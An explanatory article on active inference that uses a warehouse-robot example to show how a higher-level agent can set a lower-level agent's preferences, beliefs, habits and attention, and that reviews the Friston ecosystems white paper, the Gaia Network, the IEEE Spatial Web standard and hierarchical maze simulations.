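# Setting the preferences of lower-level active-inference agents from above

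## How an active-inference agent holds a preference, and how another agent can set it

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act, and a method for building artificial agents. It comes from theoretical neuroscience, mainly the work of Karl Friston, and researchers in robotics, psychology and machine learning also use it. According to the theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of its world and tries to keep its observations consistent with that model. When an observation does not fit, the agent can revise its beliefs or act so that later observations fit better.

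An active-inference agent's goals take the form of a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent acts to bring about the outcomes that the distribution makes likely. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) uses body temperature as an example. A person who finds their temperature at 35 °C is "surprised" in the theory's sense, and has a motive to avoid such surprises.

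Whoever sets the distribution therefore steers the agent. This matters for proposals that link many such agents. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024), for example, proposes ecosystems of people and nested artificial agents. An agent that supplies another's expectations is the superordinate agent, and the one that receives them is the subordinate. Whether the subordinate does what the superordinate wanted depends on how a single agent stores and uses a preference.

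### The model inside the agent

The agent's generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden states of the world and the observations that those states produce. The common version, with discrete states and time steps, has five parts, which the literature labels with letters. Take a warehouse robot that carries parcels to a dock:

| Part | What it holds | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
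| A | Probability of each observation, given each hidden state | How often the camera reads the dock's sign when the robot is at the dock |
| B | Probability of the next state, given the present state and an action | Where the robot ends up if it drives forward |
| C | Prior preferences, a distribution over outcomes | "Parcel at the dock" has a high probability |
| D | Beliefs about the initial state | Where the robot takes itself to be when it starts |
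| E | Habits, a prior over plans | The route it favours before comparing routes |

Strictly speaking, C is separate from the model. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, points out that the model already implies a "forecast" distribution over observations, which is distinct from the "target" distribution that holds the preferences. The robot can forecast that it will get stuck while its target is still the dock.

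A Markov blanket separates the agent from its surroundings. This is the set of variables through which all influence between the two passes: sensory states carry influence inwards and active states carry it outwards. The robot never has direct access to the hidden states, so it must estimate them from its sensory states. Exact Bayesian updating is often too expensive, and the agent instead looks for the approximate belief Q(s) that minimises the variational free energy:

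F = KL( Q(s) ‖ P(s) ) − E[ ln P(o | s) ]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the first puts more probability where the second puts little. E is an average over Q(s). The first term, complexity, measures how far the agent's new beliefs are from its prior beliefs. The second, accuracy, measures how well the new beliefs account for the observation. A good estimate fits the observation while changing the prior beliefs as little as possible.

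### How the agent ranks its plans

Variational free energy scores beliefs about observations that the agent already has. To choose a plan it needs a score for observations that have not yet arrived, and that score is the expected free energy, G. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, gives it in two equivalent forms. For a plan π, the first is risk plus ambiguity:

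G(π) = KL( Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C) ) + E[ H( P(o | s) ) ]

Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts under the plan and the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is the average entropy (H) of observations given the states, so a plan scores badly if it leads to places where readings say little about what is going on. Rearranging the terms gives the second form:

G(π) = − I(s ; o | π) − E[ ln P(o | C) ]

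Here I is the information the agent expects its observations to give about the hidden states. The agent favours plans with lower G. G is lower when the agent expects a plan to teach it something or to lead to preferred outcomes, and the two effects add together.

The agent may take the plan with the lowest G, or it may choose at random with probabilities proportional to exp(−G). *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) accounts for habits by multiplying exp(−G) by each plan's prior probability. Its formula also includes a complexity penalty, which is zero if the agent plans with its model's own predictions. Some versions leave out habits, such as the one in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025), where expected free energy determines the whole prior over plans.

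### Why write a preference as a probability?

Reinforcement learning, the more familiar approach, gives an agent a numerical reward and trains it to collect as much as possible. Rewards and preferences are easy to convert into each other. Nuijten and colleagues describe a preference distribution as proportional to an exponentiated reward, and *Active Inference with People* (2026) treats the logarithm of the preference as a reward function. Torresan and colleagues conclude that choosing C amounts to designing a reward function and has the same difficulties.

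Murray-Smith and colleagues treat a reward as a fixed property of the environment and a preference as a part of the agent's beliefs that can change with its priorities. The distinction is more about where the value is specified than about the mathematics, but it matters for control from above because a higher-level agent can change a parameter in the lower-level agent without changing the environment.

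Log preferences also differ from rewards in that their scale matters. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the plan chosen by an agent that only maximises reward. Multiplying an active-inference agent's log preferences by ten can change its plan, because the agent adds them to information gain, which is measured in the same unit (the nat, of which one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69). How sharply a superordinate states a preference therefore determines how much curiosity that preference can outweigh.

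An agent would reason badly if it treated its goal as a fact about the future, even though the goal is called a "belief". A planner that conditions on success tends to assume that chance events will go its way, whether or not its actions can make them do so. Nuijten and colleagues discuss this problem as "optimistic inference".

### A command that loses to curiosity

Suppose the superordinate wants the robot to bring a parcel to the dock. It sets C so that "parcel at the dock" has probability p and "parcel on the overflow shelf" has 1 − p. The robot has two plans, and each leads to its destination with certainty. The route to the dock teaches it nothing. The route to the shelf passes a side corridor that is equally likely to be blocked or clear, and the robot will see which, so this plan yields one bit. C is flat over the possible corridor readings, which means that they add the same constant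 to both scores and drop out of the comparison. That leaves:

G(dock) = − ln p

G(shelf) = − ln(1 − p) − ln 2

The robot goes to the dock only if ln( p / (1 − p) ) is greater than ln 2, that is, if p exceeds 2/3. At p = 0.8, the dock has the lower score (0.22, against 0.92 for the shelf), and the robot obeys. At p = 0.6, the shelf has the lower score (0.22, against 0.51 for the dock), and the robot goes to look at the corridor.

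The robot in the second case is working correctly. It prefers the dock, as instructed, but too weakly. *Active Inference* (2026), which treats active inference as a way to characterise agency in AI systems, makes the general point that when such an agent behaves unexpectedly, the fault is in its beliefs, preferences or model assumptions, because the decision rule is always the same.

### What a superordinate can set

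The obvious thing to change is C, but this takes more care than naming the wanted outcome. Kouw tested this on a grid with two goal cells, only one of which paid out in each trial. A cue at the end of a dead-end corridor revealed which one. One agent's preferences put 0.998 on the reward and 0.001 each on a loss and on nothing happening. Because delay was as unwelcome to it as losing, it never visited the cue. It rushed to the nearest goal and found the right one in 45% of 200 trials. Kouw then rewrote the preferences so that guessing without the cue was worse than waiting. With the same grid and wanted outcome, the agent now visited the cue every time and reached the right goal in all but one of the 200 trials. A superordinate that specifies only the outcome it wants, without considering how the unwanted outcomes compare, may get an agent that guesses instead of checking the cue.

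C can also change between time steps to set a path of intermediate goals. Torresan and colleagues compared agents with and without such a path on a three-by-three grid, using ten agents of each kind over 200 episodes. They also varied whether the preference was "hard", with nearly all the probability on one state, or "soft". With intermediate goals, all the hard-preference agents reached the target from the eighth episode onwards, while the soft-preference agents occasionally missed it. Without intermediate goals, soft preferences did marginally better. The environment is tiny, but the result suggests that a sharper preference is not always more effective.

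Sharpness is called precision. For a bell curve, it is the inverse of the variance. For a list of outcomes, one can adjust it by raising each probability to a power and rescaling the results to sum to one. Doubling the precision of the command means squaring the robot's 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. The 0.69 is just past the threshold of 2/3, so the robot goes to the dock.

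A superordinate can get the same result without changing C. If it sets D so that the robot is already 90% sure the corridor is clear, the robot expects to gain only 0.33 nats of information by looking. That is less than its 0.41-nat preference for the dock at p = 0.6, so it obeys. It would do so even if the superordinate's claim about the corridor were false. The robot expects to learn less by checking when its belief is more precise.

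*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) gives a more general result behind this. For an agent that maximises expected return, certain shifts of weight between probabilities and returns leave every choice unchanged. Observed choices alone may therefore not be enough to tell whether a superordinate has changed what a subordinate wants or what it believes.

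Another agent can also steer the robot by changing the robot's habits, E. If E gives the dock route a prior probability above 4/7 (about 0.57), a robot that picks the most probable plan will obey at p = 0.6. A more precise E, with most of its probability on one route, can override a clear preference for the other destination.

The superordinate can also influence which messages the subordinate attends to. Murray-Smith and colleagues describe attention as selectively weighting, or switching off, the states of the Markov blanket. A robot that ignores its corridor sensor has nothing to learn from the detour, and its threshold falls to one half. But if a superordinate sends its instructions as messages, these too must cross the blanket, and a robot that gives them no weight will never receive the new preference. (What happens when a handed-down preference meets one that the subordinate already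 has is a separate problem.)

### Telling whether the preference arrived

The names used here for the ways this can go right or wrong are labels of convenience, not established terms in active inference. Let I(o) be the distribution of outcomes that the superordinate intends, and R(o) the distribution that the subordinate produces over many runs. KL( R ‖ I ) is a reasonable measure of the mismatch. It resembles the risk term but uses real outcomes instead of predicted ones.

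Suppose the superordinate wants 80% of parcels at the dock and 20% on the shelf, and sets C to exactly that in each of three cases. If the corridor holds no information and the robot picks plans with probability proportional to exp(−G), it produces the 80/20 split. The divergence is zero, which is faithful transfer. If the corridor holds its one bit of information again, the same robot delivers only two thirds of the parcels to the dock. This weakening of the preference is called dilution, and the divergence is about 0.05 nats. If the robot instead always takes the plan with the lowest G, every parcel goes to the dock and the divergence is 0.22 nats. This is amplification, because the preference has a stronger effect than the superordinate intended.

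Reinterpretation occurs when a preference means something different to the agent that receives it than to the agent that set it. Suppose the robot recognises the dock by its sign, and a similar sign hangs over the neighbouring bay. The robot may produce "dock sign" readings 80% of the time, as instructed, while many of the parcels end up in the wrong place. The divergence is zero when measured over the robot's readings and shows up only when outcomes are counted in the superordinate's own terms, so R has to be measured in those terms.

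The divergence measures the size of a mismatch, but to identify its kind, one has to look at which outcomes received the probability. I and C can also differ on purpose. For example, a superordinate that knows about the corridor and that the robot picks its plans at random in this way could get its 80/20 split by setting p to 8/9.

It is important to use realised outcomes when judging whether an agent has carried out a command, because the agent computes risk only from predicted outcomes, and a low computed risk is weak evidence of success. Torresan and colleagues found that agents without intermediate goals came to rate some failing routes above successful ones. The agents had seldom tried those failing routes, so their predictions were spread over many states, and a vague prediction diverges less from a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong place does. The share of agents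 reaching the target fell sharply around the fiftieth episode before it recovered.

### Which expected free energy?

All the thresholds above depend on the definition of G, and researchers have not settled on one. Champion and colleagues examine four formulations and find no satisfactory starting point for deriving them all. They can derive all four from risk over observations, but know of no rigorous general justification for starting there. Starting from risk over states has a justification, but yields only two of the four.

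Work from 2026 still differs on this point, with Kouw defining preferences over observations and Nuijten and colleagues defining them over states. This choice can determine whether the warehouse robot obeys. Suppose its corridor sensor returns a blank on the way to the dock, and its preferences over states don't depend on whether the corridor is blocked. Risk over states plus ambiguity then assigns no value to what the detour reveals, so the threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/2 and a command at p = 0.6 succeeds. Nuijten and colleagues add a novelty term, but it rewards learning about the model's parameters, so it would restore that value only if the designer had coded the corridor as a parameter.

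Another difficulty is that the standard score applies to fixed sequences of actions. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) notes that it does not represent how later choices would depend on later observations. This matters for a robot that might look down the corridor before deciding where to take the parcel.

Researchers also disagree about how to represent curiosity. Nuijten and colleagues build it into the generative model as additional priors. Kouw objects to treating desired outcomes of inference as prior knowledge. He instead requires the agent to gather at least as much information as the entropy of its preferences, so a vaguer preference calls for more exploration. The agent solves for the weight on information gain that meets this requirement. A weight of one gives the usual expected free energy, and a weight of zero removes curiosity. With a weight of two, the robot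 would go to the dock only if p were above 0.8. In Kouw's main grid experiment, no plan could supply the required information, and the weight rose to its ceiling of 1,000. At that weight, the robot would go to the corridor for any realistic value of p.

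## What the main proposals say about who sets whose preferences

Three connected proposals would link active-inference agents, or systems like them, on a large scale. The white paper by Friston and colleagues sets out the theory. The Gaia Network, a proposal by Rafael Kaufmann, Roman Leventov and colleagues, applies similar ideas to scientific models and business decisions. The Spatial Web standard covers the messages, permissions and rules that agents in such a network would need. All three have levels of some kind, but setting preferences from above plays a smaller part than one might expect.

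### A hierarchy that grows from below

In the first version of the white paper, released in December 2022, Friston and colleagues argue that the most advanced AI will emerge from many interacting systems instead of one very large one. Their examples come from biology. A school of fish can sense how light changes over a wide area even though each fish detects only the light around it, and a person's intelligence depends on the joint activity of neurons. Friston and colleagues call this arrangement "nested intelligences", because intelligent things are made of smaller things that are also intelligent to some degree. The same cycle of perceiving and acting recurs at every level, and each level emerges from interactions at the level below.

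Agents form a larger intelligence when they can predict and understand each other, and for this they need to share at least part of a generative model. The authors illustrate the point with six people in a dark room, each of whom touches a different part of an elephant. They quickly agree on what is in the room because they all have the concepts of a trunk, a leg and a tail, and words for them. According to the white paper, any group of active-inference agents will come to share some parts of a model through their interactions, and shared goals emerge from these shared models. (Other work treats such goals formally as "shared protentions", or anticipations that several agents have in common.)

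On this account, an individual agent's preferences define what kind of thing it is. Some are precise, such as the preference not to be eaten, and others are loose, such as a mild liking for coffee over tea. This suits animals better than robots, because somebody still has to decide what kind of thing a warehouse robot is, and the theory does not specify who.

The group influences its members mainly because they have to understand it. Friston and colleagues write that individuals at one level try to model the internal states of the level above. A member therefore learns about the group much as a new employee works out how an office runs. They also think that this kind of collective can emerge only from agents with different knowledge and experience, and they count the loss of healthy diversity among the "pathologies of alignment". A superordinate that gave all its subordinates the same sharp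 preferences would risk losing that diversity.

### One graph divided among many agents

The white paper's technical proposal is message passing on a factor graph. A generative model can often be written as a product of smaller pieces, or factors. For example, a model of an object might have one factor for what the object is and another for where it is. In a factor graph, each factor is a node, and the nodes update each other by sending messages along the edges. Each message contains the numbers that specify a probability distribution, such as a list of probabilities, or the mean and variance of a bell curve.

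Friston and colleagues imagine one vast graph divided into many small ones, each of which is an agent. Messages inside a small graph are the agent's reasoning, and messages between small graphs are communication. Two agents can communicate about a topic if both have a copy of the relevant factor, and each can then learn about things only the other can observe.

Suppose the warehouse robot and a scheduling agent above it share a factor for whether the side corridor is clear. The scheduler's evidence favours "clear" by 9 to 1, and the robot's camera evidence favours "blocked" by 3 to 1. If the evidence is independent and neither has other information, they combine it by multiplying the odds, which gives 3 to 1 in favour of "clear", or a probability of 75% for both agents. The scheduler has raised the robot's probability from 25%, but the robot has also lowered the scheduler's from 90%.

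Messages on a factor graph normally travel both ways along an edge. The white paper by Friston and colleagues treats preferences as part of the generative model, so two agents could in principle share a preference factor. But if a scheduler and a robot shared one, the robot's preferences would feed back into the scheduler's. To hand down a preference unchanged, a designer would have to block the return messages or fix the scheduler's distribution in advance. The paper does not work out either option.

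The paper's clearest statement about top-down control concerns attention. In the simple case, each agent attends to the messages from which it expects to learn the most. But in a hierarchy, factors at higher levels can control which messages the lower levels select. The paper bases this claim on simulations of hierarchical processing in the brain and presents it as a reason to explore the subject further.

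Controlling an agent's attention can strongly affect what it does. As the robot example showed, an agent that ignores its corridor sensor will act on a weaker preference for the dock. But if it prefers the shelf, switching off the sensor will not send it to the dock.

The white paper provides a framework in which higher-level agents could supply the preferences of lower-level ones, but it gives no worked example. The idea that they do so is partly other people's interpretation of the paper. That interpretation is natural because higher levels in a hierarchical Bayesian model supply priors to lower ones, and active inference treats preferences as priors. Some later designs, such as Wen's hierarchy of language-based agents, make the transfer of preferences between levels explicit.

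### The stages of development

Friston and colleagues end with a roadmap of five stages and rate the last four by how far the work had progressed. The ratings below are from the January 2024 version.

| Stage | What the system does | Theory | Proof of principle | Deployment at scale | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0: Systemic | Maps inputs to outputs to optimise a value function, as in deep learning | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | None |
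| S1: Sentient | Chooses plans for their expected information and preferred outcomes | Established | Established | Provisional | 6 months |
| S2: Sophisticated | Also considers what it will come to believe if it acts | Established | Established | Provisional | 1 year |
| S3: Sympathetic | Recognises the dispositions of users and other AI systems and takes their perspective | Established | Provisional | Provisional | 2 years |
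| S4: Shared | Forms a collective with other such systems and with people | Established | Aspirational | Aspirational | 8 years |

("Sentient" here means responsive to sensory impressions. The authors do not claim that S1 systems are conscious.)

In the white paper's theory column, "established" means only that belief updating has a formal calculus with clear links to the physics of self-organising systems. For S4, the white paper cites four works, including a 2021 model of collective intelligence by Kaufmann and two co-authors. A proof of principle requires working software, which was still an aspiration for S4. The white paper does cite numerical experiments in which agents come to share a model, but these fall well short of a networked ecosystem with several levels.

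S4 is also the stage at which control between levels would matter most, but the roadmap includes no controller. It describes people as "integral participants" in the collective and only briefly mentions the question of authority and power.

### The Gaia Network

The Gaia Network's designers compare it to the World Wide Web, with causal models in place of pages. Each model has a target, such as one farm or all farms. A model can contain another model, describe the same target more abstractly, or exchange information with it. A Gaia agent is a model plus the data feeds, and sometimes the actuators, that connect it to its target. Several agents can offer competing models of the same target, and users choose the ones that predict best.

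This proposal does have an explicit channel for priors. In one example, a plant geneticist wants to know how much a new strain of maize increases yields. She labels each parameter in her statistical model with an entry from a shared vocabulary, and the software looks up other studies' results and combines them into her prior. (She can switch this off for the parameters she is studying, to see what her own data contribute.) When she publishes, the network passes her updated estimates to related studies and to more general models, such as a forecast of global food security.

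The combined result is a "pooled distribution", whose parameters are typically weighted averages of those from the individual studies. Suppose one study estimates that the strain raises yields by 10% and another 16%. A user who gives the first study twice the weight of the second gets a pooled mean of 12%, while one who weights them equally gets 13%. Each participant sets its own weights with a "trust model", which might be based on how useful a study has been to others or on its publisher's credentials. The designers expect participants' trust models to become similar over time, but their argument for this is heuristic.

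Influence in this part of the network therefore depends largely on how much weight the recipient decides to give each sender. The priors also concern how the world works, so they include what yield the geneticist should expect but not what yield she should want.

Preferences come in when someone uses a decision engine, a program that queries the network to compare plans. In the designers' example, a farm manager is considering regenerative farming. The engine draws on models that have learned from crop experiments and other farms, and simulates different combinations of seeds, products and practices. It estimates the yield and the risk of crop failure at the next harvest, along with longer-term effects on soil health and herbicide resistance. A food company could run a similar query across its suppliers' models and get a list of the investment portfolios that no alternative beats on every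 goal. In both cases, whoever makes the query supplies the goals.

Some decision engines would have a more directive role. The designers describe engines that plan for several parties at once and draw up contracts to bring their goals closer together. They also compare decision engines to regulators, which sometimes require businesses to change their models, such as the risk models banks use, and can also break up organisations or create new ones. The Gaia agents resulting from such changes would then influence the decisions of the people they advise.

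This control from above works mostly by changing what the lower-level agent believes. A bank with a new risk model may lend less even though it wants profit as much as before. Whether its beliefs or its preferences changed makes little difference to the immediate outcome, but it could matter a great deal to anyone who later tries to find out why the bank lent less.

The designers have not settled who should direct the decision engines. They want agents to take stakeholders' preferences into account, but leave open who qualifies as a stakeholder and how to combine and weight those preferences. They plan to rely on other AI governance projects to answer these questions. Their diagram of the network shows human control over decision engines as a small arrow labeled "Review and oversight", and they acknowledge that it stands for a lot of unfinished work.

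The company Digital Gaia built a prototype, Fangorn, in the first half of 2023. One partner was Savimbo, which manages community-led agroecology projects in Colombia. Each node in Fangorn represented a plot of land. It selected a suitable model, combined satellite data with reports from land managers, and predicted the land's future condition. It shared its estimates with other nodes and, where the model allowed, recommended actions to improve measures of the land's health. These measures served as the node's prior preference, and the node did not set them.

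According to the designers, pilot users asked for a production version, but the team lacked the funding to make one. The team had also not fully implemented or validated the design's trust models or its economic system, which would use reductions in free energy to price knowledge. The designers say that neither is crucial for a small, controlled pilot, but that both would be relevant in a large, open network. Since the trust models determine how much weight each contributor gets, the pilot provides little evidence about who would have influence in a network with careless or dishonest members. When a critic objected that the plan was too ambitious, the designers agreed that its chances of overall success and wide uptake were low.

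### Permissions and rules in the Spatial Web standard

Agents that share factors need a common format for their messages. Friston and colleagues note that each message would have to identify the factor it concerns and its source. They point to a standard then under development at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which approved it on 28 May 2025 as IEEE 2874-2025, the standard for the "Spatial Web", a network of devices, software agents, people and places.

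The standard and the white paper share many contributors, so support for one is not independent support for the other. IEEE (2025) lists Gabriel René, a co-author of the white paper, as chair of the working group, and the standard has the same content as a document that the Spatial Web Foundation supplied.

According to IEEE, the standard specifies credentials that control who may create, retrieve, update or delete devices, locations, users and data. It also specifies a contract language that people and machines can read, so that software can carry out legal, financial and physical activities automatically. The IEEE P2874 Working Group's *Spatial Web Protocol, Architecture and Governance* gives more detail on rules, but it is an undated set of slides about a draft, and the final text may differ.

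The slides divide the network into "domains", which can be places, organisations, people, things or ideas. A domain authority sets the norms for its domain, including the terms on which agents may make contracts there. An agent that wants to do something describes it as an "activity" with preconditions and consequences, and one of the preconditions may be a credential. The authority can approve the activity, prohibit it, ask for changes, or create a more detailed version and approve that instead. To speed up negotiation, authorities can specify in advance which changes they will require, and agents can specify which changes they will accept.

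These rules restrict what an agent does without necessarily changing what it prefers. In the warehouse example, the robot's curiosity about the corridor outweighs its weak preference for the dock. If the warehouse's domain authority prohibits trips to the overflow shelf, the robot takes the parcel to the dock because it has no other plan left, and the superordinate gets the outcome it wanted. But if the robot moves to a warehouse without this rule, it will go back to the shelf.

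The working group also wants agents to regulate themselves and to reason about norms. An active-inference agent could do this by expecting forbidden activities to fail, which would be a belief about the effects of its actions, or by having a prior preference for following the rules. These would lead to different behavior when the agent expects nobody to enforce the rules.

More than one authority may set norms for the same activity. The slides give business, state and national norms as an example, and note that a rule may conflict with one from a higher-level domain. The architecture must be able to represent these conflicts, and norms should go through the same kind of validation as activities. This validation would help expose conflicts, but it doesn't settle which norm should take precedence.

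The slides also include a rating system for agents, from L0 to L4, as a foundation for governing them. The levels follow the white paper's S0 to S4 closely, and four of the five have nearly the same names. A higher rating indicates greater capability but does not in itself entitle an agent to instruct a lower-rated one.

### Where the projects stand in 2026

IEEE lists 2874-2025 as an active standard, but much of the practical work remains. The undated page *ieee spatial web standard approved* lists six components, including the modelling language, the transaction protocol and governance. Developers were still writing implementation standards for the first five, and a recommended practice for governance was to follow. The identifier specification, the Spatial Web Foundation's *The did:swid DID Method* (2025), was still an editor's draft at version 0.1.

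The project has lost its main commercial backer. VERSES AI, whose research lab produced the white paper, had said that it was embedding the Spatial Web standards in Genius, its platform for building agents. In February 2026, the company announced that its founders, René and Dan Mapes, had resigned (VERSES AI, 2026). It then concentrated on finance. According to *VERSES® Expands Commercial Relationship with Major Global Investment Firm* (2026), it had built an active-inference model of financial markets to inform a client's asset allocation. It also licensed Genius to another company for an initial fee of $350,000 (*Prodigii Licenses VERSES® Technology*, 2026). Neither announcement describes agents that set each other's preferences.

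On 18 June 2026, VERSES AI announced that it was ending its AI operations and looking for strategic alternatives. By July, its interim chief executive and its chief financial officer had resigned, and the company warned that it might not find a deal that would let it keep operating. These events make the white paper's eight-year schedule for S4 harder to believe, but they are little evidence about whether the theory is right, because companies can fail for many reasons.

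The table below compares the three proposals. "Priors" covers both beliefs about the world and preferences, because the proposals often treat the two differently.

| Proposal | Who sets priors or rules | Channel | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystems white paper | Mostly the agents themselves, as they come to share parts of a model. The source of an artificial agent's first preferences is left open. | Messages about shared factors, and control by higher levels over which messages lower levels select | Theory and software for single agents. A proof of principle for S4 was still an aspiration in January 2024. |
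| Gaia Network | Other models supply beliefs, and each recipient decides how to weight them. Stakeholders supply preferences, by a method not yet settled. | Pooled distributions, queries from decision engines, and changes to an agent's model | A 2023 prototype for land use, without fully implemented trust models or economics |
| Spatial Web standard | Domain authorities set rules for activities. These need not change an agent's preferences. | Credentials, contracts, and approval or modification of activities | An approved standard, with implementation standards still under development |

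## How a goal passes from one level to the next

The large-scale proposals don't specify how a goal would pass from one agent to the agent below it. Most working examples come from neuroscience and robotics, where researchers build a single agent with two or more levels. The higher level makes slow, abstract decisions, such as where to go next, and the lower level controls individual movements.

A cycle starts when the higher level estimates its situation from the lower level's latest report. It compares its plans by expected free energy and picks one. The plan predicts a state that the lower level should reach, and this prediction becomes the lower level's prior preference, C. The lower level plans and acts until it reaches that state, then reports that it has arrived. In some designs, it also reports its remaining error along the way. The higher level updates its beliefs and either moves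 on to the next step or revises the plan.

In the warehouse, the scheduler would infer that a parcel is waiting, choose "parcel at the dock" as the next state, and set the robot's C to favor that state. The robot would work out the turns for itself. Once it reported the delivery, the scheduler would choose the next job.

### A maze with a rule

*Bridging Cognitive Maps* (Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues, 2024) simulates this whole cycle to explain how a rat's hippocampus and prefrontal cortex work together when the rat has to follow a rule in a maze. The maze has three corridors, with a possible reward at the end of each. The agent gets the reward only if it visits the corridors in the right order: left, centre, right, centre, then left again. After a side corridor, the right choice is always the centre, but after the centre, the agent has to remember which side it came from to choose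 the next one.

Level 1 of the agent has a map of the maze. It observes a three-by-three block of squares and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Level 2 has a map of the task. Four states are enough to represent the rule. Two of them are for the centre corridor, because the next stop depends on the previous one. Level 2's actions are trips to the end of a corridor.

The agent learned both maps with a method called a clone-structured cognitive graph. This method can assign separate hidden states to places that look the same if those places belong to different sequences of moves. That matters here because the ends of the three corridors look identical.

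Only level 2 has a preference for reward. It scores its possible trips by expected free energy and draws one at random, with better trips more likely. The chosen trip then sets C for level 1. The target state gets the highest value, and the values of the other states fall with distance from it. Level 1 can therefore find its way by looking one move ahead. These values are similar to the intermediate goals that Torresan and colleagues tested, except that they cover the whole maze and change with each new target.

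Level 1 also scores its plans by expected free energy, but its preferences are over states instead of observations. If level 2 could only set the observation "end of a corridor" as the goal, any of the three corridors would meet it. Level 2 can specify a particular corridor by setting a state in level 1's map as the goal.

Level 1 sends a message upwards when its free energy reaches a threshold. The designers tied this threshold to the highest value in C, so level 1 sends the message only when it has arrived at the target and assigns a fairly high probability to its location. The message contains only the most probable state in level 1's distribution. Level 2 then checks whether there is a reward. It combines the result with the reported location and its own last action to infer its position in the task, and the next cycle begins.

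### Why the higher level takes one action at a time

Level 2 changes state only when level 1 reaches its target. Until then, the trip level 2 chose stays the same, so level 1 has only one higher-level action to consider when it plans. Many small movements fit inside one step of the task.

This saves a lot of computation. Suppose each trip takes ten moves and the agent has three possible moves each time. A planner without levels that looked two trips ahead would have to compare 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences. Planning each trip separately would reduce this to 59,049 sequences per trip, and the breadcrumb trail reduces it further, to three options at each move.

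The disadvantage is that level 1 can't prepare for its next trip, because it is given only its current target. A warehouse robot, for example, would have no reason to park facing the exit, even if that would help with its next job. Level 2 also can't call off a trip halfway through, because it receives no new information until level 1 arrives.

### How well the maze agent performs

The experiment consisted of 20 trials of 300 steps, each starting the agent at a random position. The agent made nearly all the easy choices (from a side corridor to the centre) and more than 80% of the hard ones (from the centre to a side) correctly. It did much better than an agent that chose corridors at random.

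These results depend on both whether level 2 picks the right corridor and whether level 1 gets there. The researchers also tested level 1 separately, starting it from 16 positions, facing each of four directions, with each of the three corridor ends as a goal. It reached the goal within 30 steps in all 192 cases. This test comes close to measuring faithful transfer directly, although it did not involve level 2. When the researchers replaced the map with an ordinary hidden Markov model, level 1 succeeded in only 23 cases, or 32 with a fine-tuned version. The simpler model could not tell the corridor ends apart, so it could not reliably represent the goal.

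Most mistakes in the full task therefore probably arise at level 2. One likely cause is that level 2 draws its trips at random. When the researchers made the agent follow its scores more strictly, it became nearly perfect at the hard choices as well. But the share of four-visit sequences that followed the rule was 80%, compared with 86% under the original setting.

Level 2 also needs to remember what it has already done. In one experiment, the researchers stopped it from carrying its beliefs forward from one visit to the next, but it still received level 1's reports. It kept making the easy choices correctly, but its hard choices fell to chance. Experimenters had found the same pattern in rats after disrupting a type of hippocampal activity. In an agent trained on three different rules, removing level 2's memory in this way reduced the share of sequences that followed the current rule from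 76% to 17%. Van de Maele and colleagues explain that without its memory, level 2 falls back on its habits, E. A lower level can thus carry out its instructions correctly while the level above gives it the wrong ones.

The undamaged agent could also revise its plans when the rule changed. When an expected reward did not appear, level 2 shifted its belief towards another rule and began choosing different corridors. Level 1 needed no retraining because the maze was the same.

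However, the designers gave the agent a lot of help. They set the preferences by hand, told level 2 that only the ends of the corridors mattered, and trained it on visits of which 75% were correct. The results show that a goal can pass reliably between two levels that were built to fit each other.

### How strongly the lower level should want the goal

In the maze model, level 2 chooses the target, but the designers fixed how strongly level 1 prefers it. *Hierarchical Active Inference* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2018) proposes a more flexible arrangement, in which a control hierarchy passes goals down while a motivational hierarchy infers the context, such as the agent's current needs. The context then influences the precision of each goal, which determines its priority.

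Suppose the warehouse robot has both a delivery goal from the scheduler and a goal of keeping its battery charged. When the battery is nearly full, the delivery goal can have the higher precision. When the battery is low, the robot can act on the charging goal first, even though it still has the delivery goal and the scheduler's instruction hasn't changed.

If this theory is right, a superordinate that sets a subordinate's goal also has to predict how the subordinate's circumstances will affect the goal's precision. The theory is about motivation in the brain, and the maze simulations don't test it because level 1's preference has the same strength on every trip.

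### Learning the higher level from the lower one

An agent can also learn what its higher-level states and actions should be. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2026) starts with an agent that explores at random and builds a table called a successor representation. Each entry, M(s, s′), is the expected time the agent will spend in state s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. The table therefore shows which states are easy to reach from which others.

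The agent groups closely connected states into "macro states". In a grid with several rooms, these match the rooms if the researchers specify the right number of groups. The agent then learns "macro actions", each of which takes it from anywhere in one macro state to an entry point in a neighbouring one.

To plan, the agent calculates a total for each state:

ν(s) = Σ M(s, s′) G(s′)

Here G(s′) is the expected free energy of state s′ for a single step, and the sum runs over all states. This avoids comparing every possible sequence of actions. The higher level uses the same formula for macro states, after adding up G for the states inside each one. It then picks the macro action that leads to the neighbouring macro state with the best total.

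Rangarajan and Rao compared this agent with a "flat" one that used the successor representation without the higher level. One test was Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The others used mazes in which the agent pushes a point around with continuous forces.

| Test | Measure | With levels | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Planning steps | 8 | 105 |
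| U-shaped maze | Planning steps | 4 | 135 |
| U-shaped maze | Goals reached | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Medium maze | Goals reached | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Large maze | Goals reached | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The number of planning steps includes only the agent's decisions. In the U-shaped maze, the hierarchical agent still made about 150 small moves to reach its goal, and it had learned its macro actions before it planned the journey. The larger mazes provide better evidence that the higher level helps. The flat agent failed in them because the goal's influence became too weak over long paths.

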